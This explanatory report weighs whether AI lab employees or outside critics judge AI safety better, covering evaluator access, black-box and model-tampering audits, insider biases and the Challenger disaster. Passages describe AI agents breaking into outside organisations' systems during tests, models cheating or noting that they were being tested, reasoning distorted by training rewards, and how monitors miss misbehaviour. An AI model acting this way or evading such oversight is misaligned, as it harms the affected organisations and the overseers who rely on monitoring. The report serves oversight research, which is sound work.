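# Whether insiders at AI labs or outside critics are better placed to judge AI safety

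## Who counts as an insider and what is being judged

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are known as labs. Much of what the public knows about the dangers of these models comes from the labs themselves, because with few exceptions only their staff can run a model before its release, look through its training data and see what it does on the company's own computers. These staff also earn a salary from the lab, often own shares in it, and would have to criticise the work of close colleagues. People outside the labs have fewer such ties but usually have access to far less information.

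Insiders are a lab's current employees and executives. Outside critics don't work for any lab and publicly assess a lab's safety claims. They may argue that the lab understates the risk or overstates it. External evaluators fall between the two groups. They are organisations outside a lab that test its models or review its risk assessments, usually by agreement with the lab.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the public has to rely on somebody who has seen the material. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat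 Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that their access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Legislators have the same problem. In September 2026, US Representative Casar's office published a letter to Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Casar had asked for the logs and for the number of times in the past year that a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. Casar says he received neither. The letter gives only his side, but it shows how little information an elected official may have.

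Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the usual difficulty in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A lab's statements may draw on an insider's access, but they lack the credibility of a source without a conflict of interest. A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. Third parties may have no such conflict, but they often cannot see enough to assess the risk. Brundage and colleagues propose to resolve this with independent auditors who have deep access. Their many co-authors include staff of METR and of Apollo Research, another evaluator, who have an interest in the proposal.

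### The range of positions

"Insider" and "outsider" are coarse labels for a job market in which people do at least ten different kinds of work. Their access to information and their ties to the lab vary independently.

| Position | What it can see | What ties it to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | In principle, anything in the company | Salary, shares, duties to the company |
| Capability researchers, who make models stronger | Models in training, results in their own area | Salary, shares, a career built on the work in question |
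| Safety staff | Test results, safeguards, incidents, draft risk assessments | Salary, shares, standing with colleagues |
| Embedded evaluators, external evaluators who work inside a lab | Close to an employee's view, minus some closed categories | The lab's continued consent |
| Contracted testers | One model or one question, for a limited time | Access, sometimes fees or free computing |
| Government institutes | Some models before release, by agreement | Little money, but a need for cooperation |
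| Former employees | What they knew on the day they left | Sometimes shares or confidentiality terms |
| Academics | Released models and published documents | Sometimes grants, computing or job prospects |
| Advocates | Mostly published documents | Usually none, though they depend on donors |
| Commentators | Published documents and what sources tell them | Usually none, though they depend on an audience |

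People with more access to a lab usually depend more on it, though there are exceptions. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that have tested models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, they found safety problems that the developers then fixed, and neither depends on a lab for revenue. An evaluator can also depend on a lab without taking a fee from it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes informal pilots from METR's early work in which AI companies gave it some non-public access and free computing for its research. A tester in that position could lose both if the relationship soured.

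People also move along the range, so sorting them into insiders and outsiders requires specifying a date. Beth Barnes spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI, left in the summer of 2022 and founded the organisation that became METR. She told TIME that she wanted a neutral third party to develop tests for AI models, and that as one of OpenAI's more openly critical employees she expected to be more effective from outside. Four years later, six METR employees were working from Anthropic's offices.

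Some insiders are worried about AI safety too, so a good deal of the evidence does not fit a division between reassured insiders and worried outsiders. By 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a public statement on pacing the development of the most capable models. The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Executives sometimes raise concerns as well. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that in June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory third-party testing and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models.

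### An older version of the dispute

Sociologists argued over the same two claims half a century ago, about a different subject. Robert Merton (1972), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, observed that groups tend to claim privileged access to certain kinds of knowledge in times of sharp social conflict. He called this the doctrine of the Insider. It also holds that Outsiders cannot get that knowledge however hard they try, because of their social position. Merton's main case was the call for a "black social science", and he saw the same pattern in claims based on sex, age, religion or nationality. The rival Outsider doctrine holds that people without a stake in the group can see what its members are too involved to see.

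Merton rejected both doctrines. He argued that granting or denying insight based on a single status is unstable, because everyone holds several statuses at once and can be an insider by one and an outsider by another. A safety researcher at a lab is an insider to the company, perhaps an outsider to the team that trains the models, and perhaps a member of the same professional circle as the lab's fiercest critics. Merton ended by examining what insiders and outsiders exchange, and how social knowledge grows out of that exchange.

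*How to Study Religion?*, a paper on research methods, notes that many sociologists and anthropologists now treat insider and outsider as a continuum. *Lessons from insiders*, on the study of crime victims, reports scholars' claims that outsiders can ask naive questions and that people may tell a "professional stranger" what they would keep from their own circle. Critics answer that outsiders may not understand the people they describe. *The Outsider Within* explains that the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins saw advantages in being both close to a group and detached from it. Someone in that position hears confidences because fewer of the group's constraints apply, and may notice patterns that full members miss. People hope for much the same from an evaluator embedded in an AI lab.

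The parallel is limited because Merton was writing about knowledge that people were supposed to have by virtue of who they were. A lab employee's inside knowledge comes largely from access to internal systems and meetings, which the company can give to someone else. That makes the lab insider's advantage easier to transfer than the one Merton's groups claimed, though the lab decides who receives it.

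### Four things to judge

Two people who disagree about whether a lab is "safe" may be judging different things. Labs publish three kinds of document relevant to safety. A safety framework is a policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. A system card describes a particular model's capabilities and risks. A risk report is the lab's own argument about how dangerous its models are and why. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every developer of such models should publish all three, and California and New York already require the first two by law. Each document raises different questions, and the evidence needed to answer them is in different places.

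The narrowest question is what a model can do. Outsiders can test a released model, but they need the lab to give them access to one it uses only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, since a model may do harm inside the company long before its release. Apollo cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and says the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo is a candidate for the deeper access it recommends, but that does not weaken its point about timing.

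Whether the safeguards work is a separate question. An outsider can attack the filters on a public product and may find a hole that the lab missed, but cannot tell whether the lab's monitoring covers every internal use of the model, an example Apollo itself gives. The assessment that Apollo agreed with OpenAI in November covers four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first three claims concern the model, but the fourth concerns the lab's ability to notice subversion and could be false even if the others were true.

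Another thing to judge is whether the company follows its own policy. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. Checking a company against its framework is largely verification, and it requires records and witnesses more than skill with models. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, the company supplied existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees, none of which the public had. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a later report, from February 2026, on the risk that AI speeds up a lab's own research. Anthropic's case in that report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that readers could see only in summary. METR had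 seen some of this material through other work with the company, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

The last question is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international standards in separating risk analysis from risk evaluation. Risk analysis establishes how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk evaluation then compares the result with criteria set beforehand to decide whether to accept the risk or reduce it. Even full access to a model does not provide those criteria. A researcher who knows exactly how well a model writes malicious code has no special authority to decide how much danger other people should bear for the sake of the product.

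### Four conditions for judging well

Anthropic's October announcement listed what evaluators need, and the French technology site Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives the list in full. They need expertise, including a sense of how tests go wrong; independence, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it; access that extends to training and safeguards; and freedom to publish. Anthropic wrote the list for its own evaluators, but if impartiality replaces independence, it fits anybody who judges a risk, including employees. The conditions are then access, competence, impartiality and freedom to speak.

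Independence, meaning a lack of ties to a lab, is different from impartiality. Others can check ties from a contract or a share register, but no document shows whether someone's judgement is impartial. An employee with a large shareholding may judge fairly, while a critic who has never taken money from a lab may have built a reputation on one conclusion. Ties are still worth checking because they are visible. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports one such concern among experts, that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

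When TIME visited METR in 2024, labs, outside evaluators and government all had limited ability to test AI safety. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said that the tests were "not ready". A member of OpenAI's own testing team described promising early signals but did not claim certainty, and an official at the US government's AI safety institute admitted to having no systematic method yet. Some of the doubt about a risk estimate comes from the state of the science, and it remains whether an insider or an outsider makes the estimate.

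Unlike the other conditions, freedom to speak determines whether anyone else benefits from a judgement, not how good the judgement is. An employee may see everything, understand it and weigh it fairly, but the public gains nothing if she cannot share her conclusions. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the July list withheld their names. The list does not give their reasons, and a reader cannot tell what an anonymous signatory could have seen.

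### A worked example

An invented example shows how access and impartiality trade off. Suppose that several people estimate what percentage of attacks would get past a lab's safeguards, and that there is a true figure. Each estimate misses by some amount. Part of the miss is constant, the bias: this person tends to come out too low, say. The rest fluctuates from one estimate to the next and averages out to zero, and its typical size is the spread (the standard deviation, whose square is the variance). If one squares the misses and averages them, the cross term between the two parts vanishes, which leaves:

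mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose an insider's estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points because she has good data, and an outsider's have a standard deviation of 15 because he has to guess at much of it. If the outsider has no bias, his mean squared error is 15² = 225. The insider's is her bias squared plus 25. She is more accurate as long as her bias is below √200, or about 14 points, which is a lot of bias. On these numbers, a reader should prefer a moderately self-serving insider to a fair-minded outsider who lacks good data.

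If better access reduces the outsider's spread to 8 points, his squared error falls to 64. The insider then keeps her lead only if her bias is below about 6 points, since its square must be less than 39. Her accuracy hasn't changed, but a reader can now overlook much less bias in her.

A reader can also average the insider's and outsider's estimates. An insider with a bias of 10 has an error of 100 + 25 = 125, and the original outsider has an error of 225. The average of their estimates has half the insider's bias, 5 points, and a variance of (25 + 225)/4 = 62.5. Its error is 25 + 62.5 = 87.5, lower than either error alone. This is a numerical example of Merton's exchange between the two roles, which helps here even though the insider is biased and the outsider is poorly informed.

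The figure of 87.5 assumes that the insider's and outsider's errors are independent. The more correlated their errors are, the less averaging helps, and if the outsider shares the insider's bias, the average can be worse than the insider's judgment alone. For example, if the outsider takes his data and framing from the lab, and with them the insider's bias of 10, the average has an error of 100 + 62.5 = 162.5, which is higher than the insider's own error. A critic with a bias of 10 in the opposite direction has an error of 325 by himself, but averaging his judgment with the insider's cancels both biases and reduces the error to 62.5. Adding more people also helps outsiders more than insiders. Averaging any number of insiders who share the bias of 10 can never bring the error below 100, while averaging three unbiased outsiders with independent errors brings it down to 75. However, real outsiders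 mostly read the same system cards, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

The model assumes that the reader knows each person's bias and spread, but for rare disasters there is almost no track record from which to estimate them. It treats access as only narrowing the spread, though a lab can also add bias by choosing what to show. Squared error counts an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, and few people see them that way when the risk is a catastrophe. The model also assumes that every estimate reaches the reader, so it leaves out insiders who think the risk is high but keep quiet. Finally, it applies only to questions that have a true figure, such as what share of attacks get through, and not to how many successful attacks a society should tolerate.

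## What employees can see that outsiders cannot

The usual argument for trusting insiders works only for some risks and some employees. The argument is that the facts that determine how dangerous a lab's AI is are not public, but employees see them and so judge the danger better. If that is right, insiders' estimates have the narrow spread assumed in the numerical example above. But neither premise is true in every case, and the conclusion doesn't quite follow from them.

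### What stays inside the company

Labs use their best models internally before they sell them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the delay at weeks or months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An outsider who tested every product Anthropic sold during that time would have learned little about the model.

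Some researchers expect labs to hold back more. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models that can carry out AI research for internal use, and 20% expected a public release. One said a lab might train a large model, never release it, and use it to train cheaper ones for customers. Twenty answers are weak evidence for a forecast, though Mythos Preview shows that a milder version of the practice already exists.

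Staff and customers may use quite different systems, even when the underlying model is the same. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that labs often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to read the company's private code, change it and start training runs. Anyone who tests the public product is therefore testing a system with more safeguards and fewer permissions.

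Training records can reveal problems that aren't visible in the finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a September paper led by the research organisation GovAI, collects several examples that labs have disclosed. Anthropic found that a configuration error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. An error like that can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less reliable evidence of what the model is doing. An outsider reading the finished model's reasoning could not tell that this had happened. Versions saved partway through training can also show how a model's behaviour changes. While OpenAI was training o3, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%.

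An agent's reasoning is valuable evidence. METR found that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read it, and 52% when they couldn't. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an earlier example from the pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating.

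Employees with access to incident logs and security records can check whether a lab's precautions work, while published summaries can mislead about this. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but it wasn't running its reasoning monitors on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The figure could be accurate for the activity it covered without reflecting that gap. Anthropic has said that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Someone has to check the company's permission records to find out what the other agents can reach.

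Employees can generally see more of a lab's internal models, training and security than outsiders can, but anybody can observe the everyday behaviour of its released products. Some relevant facts are unknown even inside the labs. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not quantified how well it screens training environments for bad incentives.

### What testing through an interface misses

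Most people outside a lab test its models the way customers use them, by sending text and reading the reply. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access. White-box access lets a tester examine the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), watch its internal calculations and retrain it. Grey-box access is anything in between. Outside-the-box access means access to the lab's code, training data, documentation and own test results. When they wrote, outside audits of the leading private models had relied almost entirely on black-box access. That finding is now out of date, because METR had more than black-box access at four labs in early 2026.

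Black-box testers can try only a small fraction of a model's possible inputs. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one input in a million. A tester who tries 100,000 inputs at random has a chance of (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%, of never seeing it. If customers then send ten million inputs a day, the failure will occur about ten times a day. Good testers choose their inputs deliberately, but so do attackers. The model may therefore be capable of worse behaviour than anything a tester finds.

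Black-box testers also struggle to explain what they find. When a request is refused, they can't tell whether the model or a separate filter refused it. Casper and colleagues give the example of a tester who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Through the interface, she can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, she can check whether the model's internal calculations differ between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. Finding no difference would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander than any number of conversations without pandering. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading a model's internals were still imperfect.

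Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much interface testing can miss. They applied eight methods meant to make a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, "unlearn" hazardous biology, producing 65 versions to test. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that used only the model's input and six that altered the model itself, for instance by retraining it briefly.

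One of the best unlearning methods cut a model's score on the test questions from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give on questions with four options. The best input attack raised the score to 28%, so a black-box tester would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack that altered the model raised it to 66%.

The better of two retraining attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Retraining took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. As a further check, the UK AI Security Institute contributed an input attack that it kept hidden from most of the team, and retraining matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65.

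Retraining shows what a model still contains, even if users of a public product might never get it out. The 66% directly measures the danger for an open or stolen model, which anyone can retrain, and is a cautious estimate for a closed one. All 65 versions came from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. The papers in favour of deeper access are also not fully independent of each other, because Stephen Casper co-wrote the 2024 paper, the tampering study and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

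*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, meaning the ability to query a model without seeing its internals, as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that the answers are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Querying also works on any model, whatever its internal design. An outside critic can use it to refute a claim of safety with a single reproducible example of dangerous behaviour. But an outsider who vouches for a model on the same kind of testing deserves much less confidence, because querying is a poor way to confirm that a model is safe.

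### How much one employee sees

A lab's staff may collectively see all the relevant evidence even if no single employee sees much of it. There is little public evidence on how labs divide information internally, but common security practice suggests that access is narrow. US federal security standards, which Charnock and colleagues cite as a model for handling evaluators, limit each user to what their assigned tasks require. The paper's benchmark for evaluators also suggests that only a small group has broad access. The benchmark is the access given to employees who conduct similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers, who work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend. An engineer who works on billing may know little more about a model's training than a careful reader of its system card.

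The volume of material also limits what employees see, and nobody may ever have read some of the logs they have permission to open. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. Their planned two days on site became six, and the AI analysis cost about $400,000. Employees face the same problem every day. At Anthropic, people review only part of what the automated checks on training flag. OpenAI has reported that its monitors are better than employees at raising concerns.

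The well-informed insider in the numerical example is therefore someone on a risk team who has looked at the question. Most of her colleagues would have a wider spread, and some might do no better than the outsider. Whether an employee raises alarms or offers reassurance, a reader should want to know which team she works on and what she has examined.

### What outsiders see better

After a model's release, much of the evidence appears outside the lab. Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analyses, media coverage and scrutiny from competitors. The lab has records of how people use its product, but those records stop when the user closes the window. If a chatbot's medical advice harms someone a month later, the patient and the doctor will probably know before the company does.

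People who never chose to use the model may also hold evidence that the lab lacks. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations, and the company did not notice at first. Each organisation could inspect its own systems, so it was better placed than Anthropic to assess the damage. But a victim can see the damage without being able to tell which model caused it or why.

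Outsiders can compare labs, too. An employee normally sees one company, and what she knows about the others may be years old or come from friends. METR assessed four labs and noted that they differ in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing. An agent with untracked computing could keep running without anyone's knowledge. The public got less of this comparison than it might have. METR says it tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies, and that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls.

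In fields such as biology and computer security, the relevant specialist may work outside the lab. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge that helps them find new ways to probe a model. In a small example from the tampering study, the UK institute's hidden attack beat retraining on five of the 65 versions. But specialists need time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to examine Astra before its release but got four, and it narrowed its assessment to fit. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. A lab's own biologists might know less about the subject but still learn more about the model, because they have it for months.

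### Whether access requires a job at the lab

The argument that employees can judge safety better because they have access applies equally to anyone else a lab gives access to. Before GPT-5's release, for example, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model from METR, an outside evaluator. METR reported that the answers made it more confident that its test results weren't misleading. By the same reasoning, an employee who resigns loses her advantage as the models she knew go out of date.

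The argument therefore supports anyone who has access, though a few of an employee's advantages are harder to give to outsiders. An employee may have years to learn how a system works, whereas SecureBio had four days. She also comes across things that nobody decided to show her, while an outsider usually sees what the lab selects and may not be able to tell what is missing. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and say that the top two aren't yet feasible. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out that the company had materially deceived it. Outside evaluators can narrow the gap by working inside the lab, where they can follow up on surprises and compare what they are told with what they observe. Charnock and colleagues expect that staff may even tell these evaluators about concerns they haven't raised with management.

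Labs can reply, as Anthropic has, that some of this evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to share. Someone who obtained a model's weights could remove its safeguards. Details of a sandbox would help an attacker escape it, and knowing a lab's training methods would help a competitor. Remote testing adds risk because the lab has to send sensitive credentials over the internet, and the evaluator's security may be weak. Brundage and colleagues agree that many of these details are legitimately confidential.

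The reply is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to keep evaluators out. In 2024, Casper and colleagues described ways to limit leaks: software that lets an auditor run any analysis on a model without copying it, secure rooms on the lab's premises, and confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. They also argued that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since labs regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. Charnock and colleagues add that a lab could bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a period after an assessment.

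Each additional person with access raises the risk of a leak, and evaluators on site may overhear things unrelated to their work. Labs may also fear embarrassment or legal trouble if an evaluator finds something wrong. Charnock and colleagues say that labs will largely have to accept that risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to find such problems. Secrecy explains why fewer outsiders have the evidence, but it gives no reason to think that an employee would interpret the same evidence better.

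How much inside access matters depends on the risk. Charnock and colleagues single out three areas that are hard to assess without it: whether the lab monitors its internal agents properly, whether it restricts what those agents can do, and whether models stay aligned throughout training and use. Tests of a finished model before release typically need only an interface. Combining their classification with the tampering results and the signals from released products gives roughly this division:

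| Question | Evidence needed | Why less may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| What does a finished model do when asked? | Answers from that model, before release if necessary | A different version may behave differently |
| Can someone restore knowledge that the lab removed? | The ability to retrain the model | Prompts may fail to bring it out |
| Did training encourage cheating or deception? | Versions saved during training, samples of training tasks | The final model may show no trace |
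| Would the lab notice a misbehaving agent? | The live monitoring system, logs, interviews with staff | Summary figures can omit the gap |
| Could an agent exceed its permissions? | Live sandboxes, permission records | Staff may not follow the written policy |
| Has a released product harmed people? | Reports from users and others affected | The lab's records cover only its own systems |

Outsiders can examine some of the evidence from inside a lab without working there. Charnock and colleagues note that a lab can let evaluators query versions of a model saved during training, using the same kind of interface as for a finished model. Inside access has the most practical support in monitoring, because METR's pilot at Anthropic had already found flaws there that would have been hard to spot from outside. The authors know of no trial of the assessments they propose for agents' permissions, and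 they warn that findings about monitoring can go out of date quickly as labs keep changing their systems.

Most critics will never get this kind of access, so they depend on what labs disclose. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that labs report on their internal models' capabilities, how staff use the models, what safeguards are in place and who oversees them. Some of this could go into public system cards and some into private reports to regulators. Critics would then know much better what to ask about, but they would still rely on the lab's account of itself.

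## Expertise and blind spots from working inside

A lab's account of itself comes from people who work with its models every day. They learn things from that work that no document contains, but it can also distort their judgement. Some of these distortions have nothing to do with money. Even if nobody at a lab owned shares in it, its staff might interpret test results differently from an outsider with the same files.

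### What people learn by doing the work

Much skill is tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't fully put it into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None managed it from published papers alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

AI labs depend on tacit skill too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that experienced staff talk to each new model before its release, in what the company calls "vibe checks". These testers know OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour well, but they also rely on taste and on how the model feels to use. Readers of a system card can learn what the testers concluded, but they don't gain the skill used to reach that conclusion.

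In 2002, Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with practitioners, so critics could gain it without building models themselves.

Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, later tested the idea on himself. He and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which of them was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two picked Collins.

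This small test showed that Collins could talk like a physicist, but not that he would have noticed a faulty detector. It still suggests that a critic can learn enough to follow an argument among insiders and ask good questions. But reading isn't enough. A critic who sees only system cards misses the conversations that build interactional expertise, while an evaluator who works alongside a lab's researchers for months has a good chance of acquiring it. Contributory expertise is also narrow, so being able to train a model doesn't give someone expertise in biology.

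### Four ways that familiarity can mislead

Sociologists and psychologists have described several errors that affect people close to a technology. These errors are easy to confuse because each can make an insider too confident.

The certainty trough comes from Donald MacKenzie's 1990 study of guidance systems for nuclear missiles, which sketched how doubt might vary with a person's distance from the work. The people who produced the accuracy figures knew which assumptions had gone into them, and were less certain than officials who were committed to the missiles and used the figures without producing them. Doubt rose again among people who were alienated from the programme or preferred a rival technology, such as crewed bombers. The trough is the low point for committed users on a graph of uncertainty against distance.

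At a lab, the researcher who designs a test for deception is a producer of its results, while an executive who quotes the score and an engineer on another team are users. MacKenzie's curve was a sketch, though, and later fieldwork complicates it. Myanna Lahsen reported in 2005 that climate modellers were not always willing or able to recognise the uncertainties in their own models, and that some scientists outside the modelling groups saw them better. The curve also can't show who is right, because it describes only how certain people feel. People alienated from a programme would presumably doubt it even if it worked perfectly.

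Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A team sees something that its design did not predict, studies it and decides that the risk is acceptable. When no disaster follows, the team starts to treat the anomaly as normal, and a slightly worse one then looks like a small step. Vaughan emphasised that people at NASA mostly followed the rules while this happened, and that both engineers and managers took part. The idea's weakness is that it is easy to apply after an accident. Teams are sometimes right to decide that an anomaly is harmless, and a historian who starts from a disaster is unlikely to come across those cases.

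Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy in 1979. People who forecast how long their own project will take tend to imagine the steps of their plan and underestimate the total. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking how long similar projects had taken. A forecast based on the plan is called the inside view, and one based on similar cases is called the outside view. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days and took about 55.

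Despite its name, the outside view is also available to insiders. Kahneman described working with a team on a school textbook that they all expected to finish in about two years. When he asked one member, an expert on curricula, about comparable teams, the expert recalled that many had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He had not used this knowledge in his own forecast. The outside view is hard to apply to a new kind of AI model because it isn't obvious which past projects resemble it, and an optimist and a pessimist may choose different ones.

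Self-selection shapes a lab's staff before anybody starts work. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that people apply to organisations that suit them, organisations hire people who fit, and those who don't fit leave. A workplace can therefore end up with shared assumptions that nobody imposed. Suppose that many equally well-informed people estimate a risk, and that their estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If everyone whose estimate is above the average refuses to work at the lab, the remaining estimates will be 4 points too low on average, and their standard deviation will fall to 3. The staff will then appear to agree more than the evidence warrants, even though nobody has changed their mind or said anything dishonest.

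There isn't much direct evidence on whether this happens at AI labs. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, some of whom criticised their field as too insular and lacking independent thought. However, the interviewees disagreed more than an outsider might have guessed. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewees were also a selected group, all at least somewhat persuaded that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and they came from across the safety field, not just from labs.

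One interviewee, Daniel Filan, gave an example of an assumption that can spread through a field. When AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was the latest success, many people expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble it. Now they expect it to resemble a language model, and Filan wondered whether they were making the same mistake. Staff may also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. To distinguish that from self-selection, one would need to know what they believed before they joined and what people who turned down similar jobs believe.

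The four errors call for different remedies, as some imaginary cases show:

| Source of error | How it might appear at a lab | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty trough | An executive cites a test score without knowing the test's weaknesses | Asking the people who built the test |
| Normalisation of deviance | Testers see the same unexplained behaviour in five models and stop reporting it | Going back to the limits that the lab set beforehand |
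| Planning fallacy | A team promises a fix before launch because its plan allows four weeks | Looking up how long earlier fixes took |
| Self-selection | Nobody on a team takes a danger seriously, because people who did took other jobs | Asking people who left or never joined |

Outsiders are the natural remedy for self-selection, and a newcomer might notice a problem the testers had stopped reporting. Another insider is often the best person to ask when the problem is the certainty trough.

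### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members, after hot gas escaped through a failed seal in a booster rocket. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a single flight near 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

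For the main engines alone, engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The Marshall engineers were within a factor of six of the outside consultant but differed from their own managers by a factor of more than 300, so someone who asked NASA for its estimate could have received either number. Feynman gathered some of these figures in informal interviews, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but a gap that wide is unlikely to come from loose wording.

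The managers fit MacKenzie's trough as committed users, but Rocketdyne's engineers don't fit so well. They were at least as close to the engine as the engineers at Marshall and were over 30 times more confident in it, though their company was also selling it. Poor communication may explain part of the managers' confidence. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the commission criticised some NASA managers for trying to resolve serious problems themselves instead of telling their superiors. Managers who never heard about a problem lacked access to the evidence rather than misjudging it.

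NASA had an outside view available in the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. A shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the record came from uncrewed rockets and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

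The seals are the standard example of normalised deviance. On earlier flights hot gas had eroded some of them, in one case to a third of the ring's radius, and the design did not allow for this. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge that stays standing under its normal load but has a beam cracked a third of the way through. An engineer would call that a failed design.

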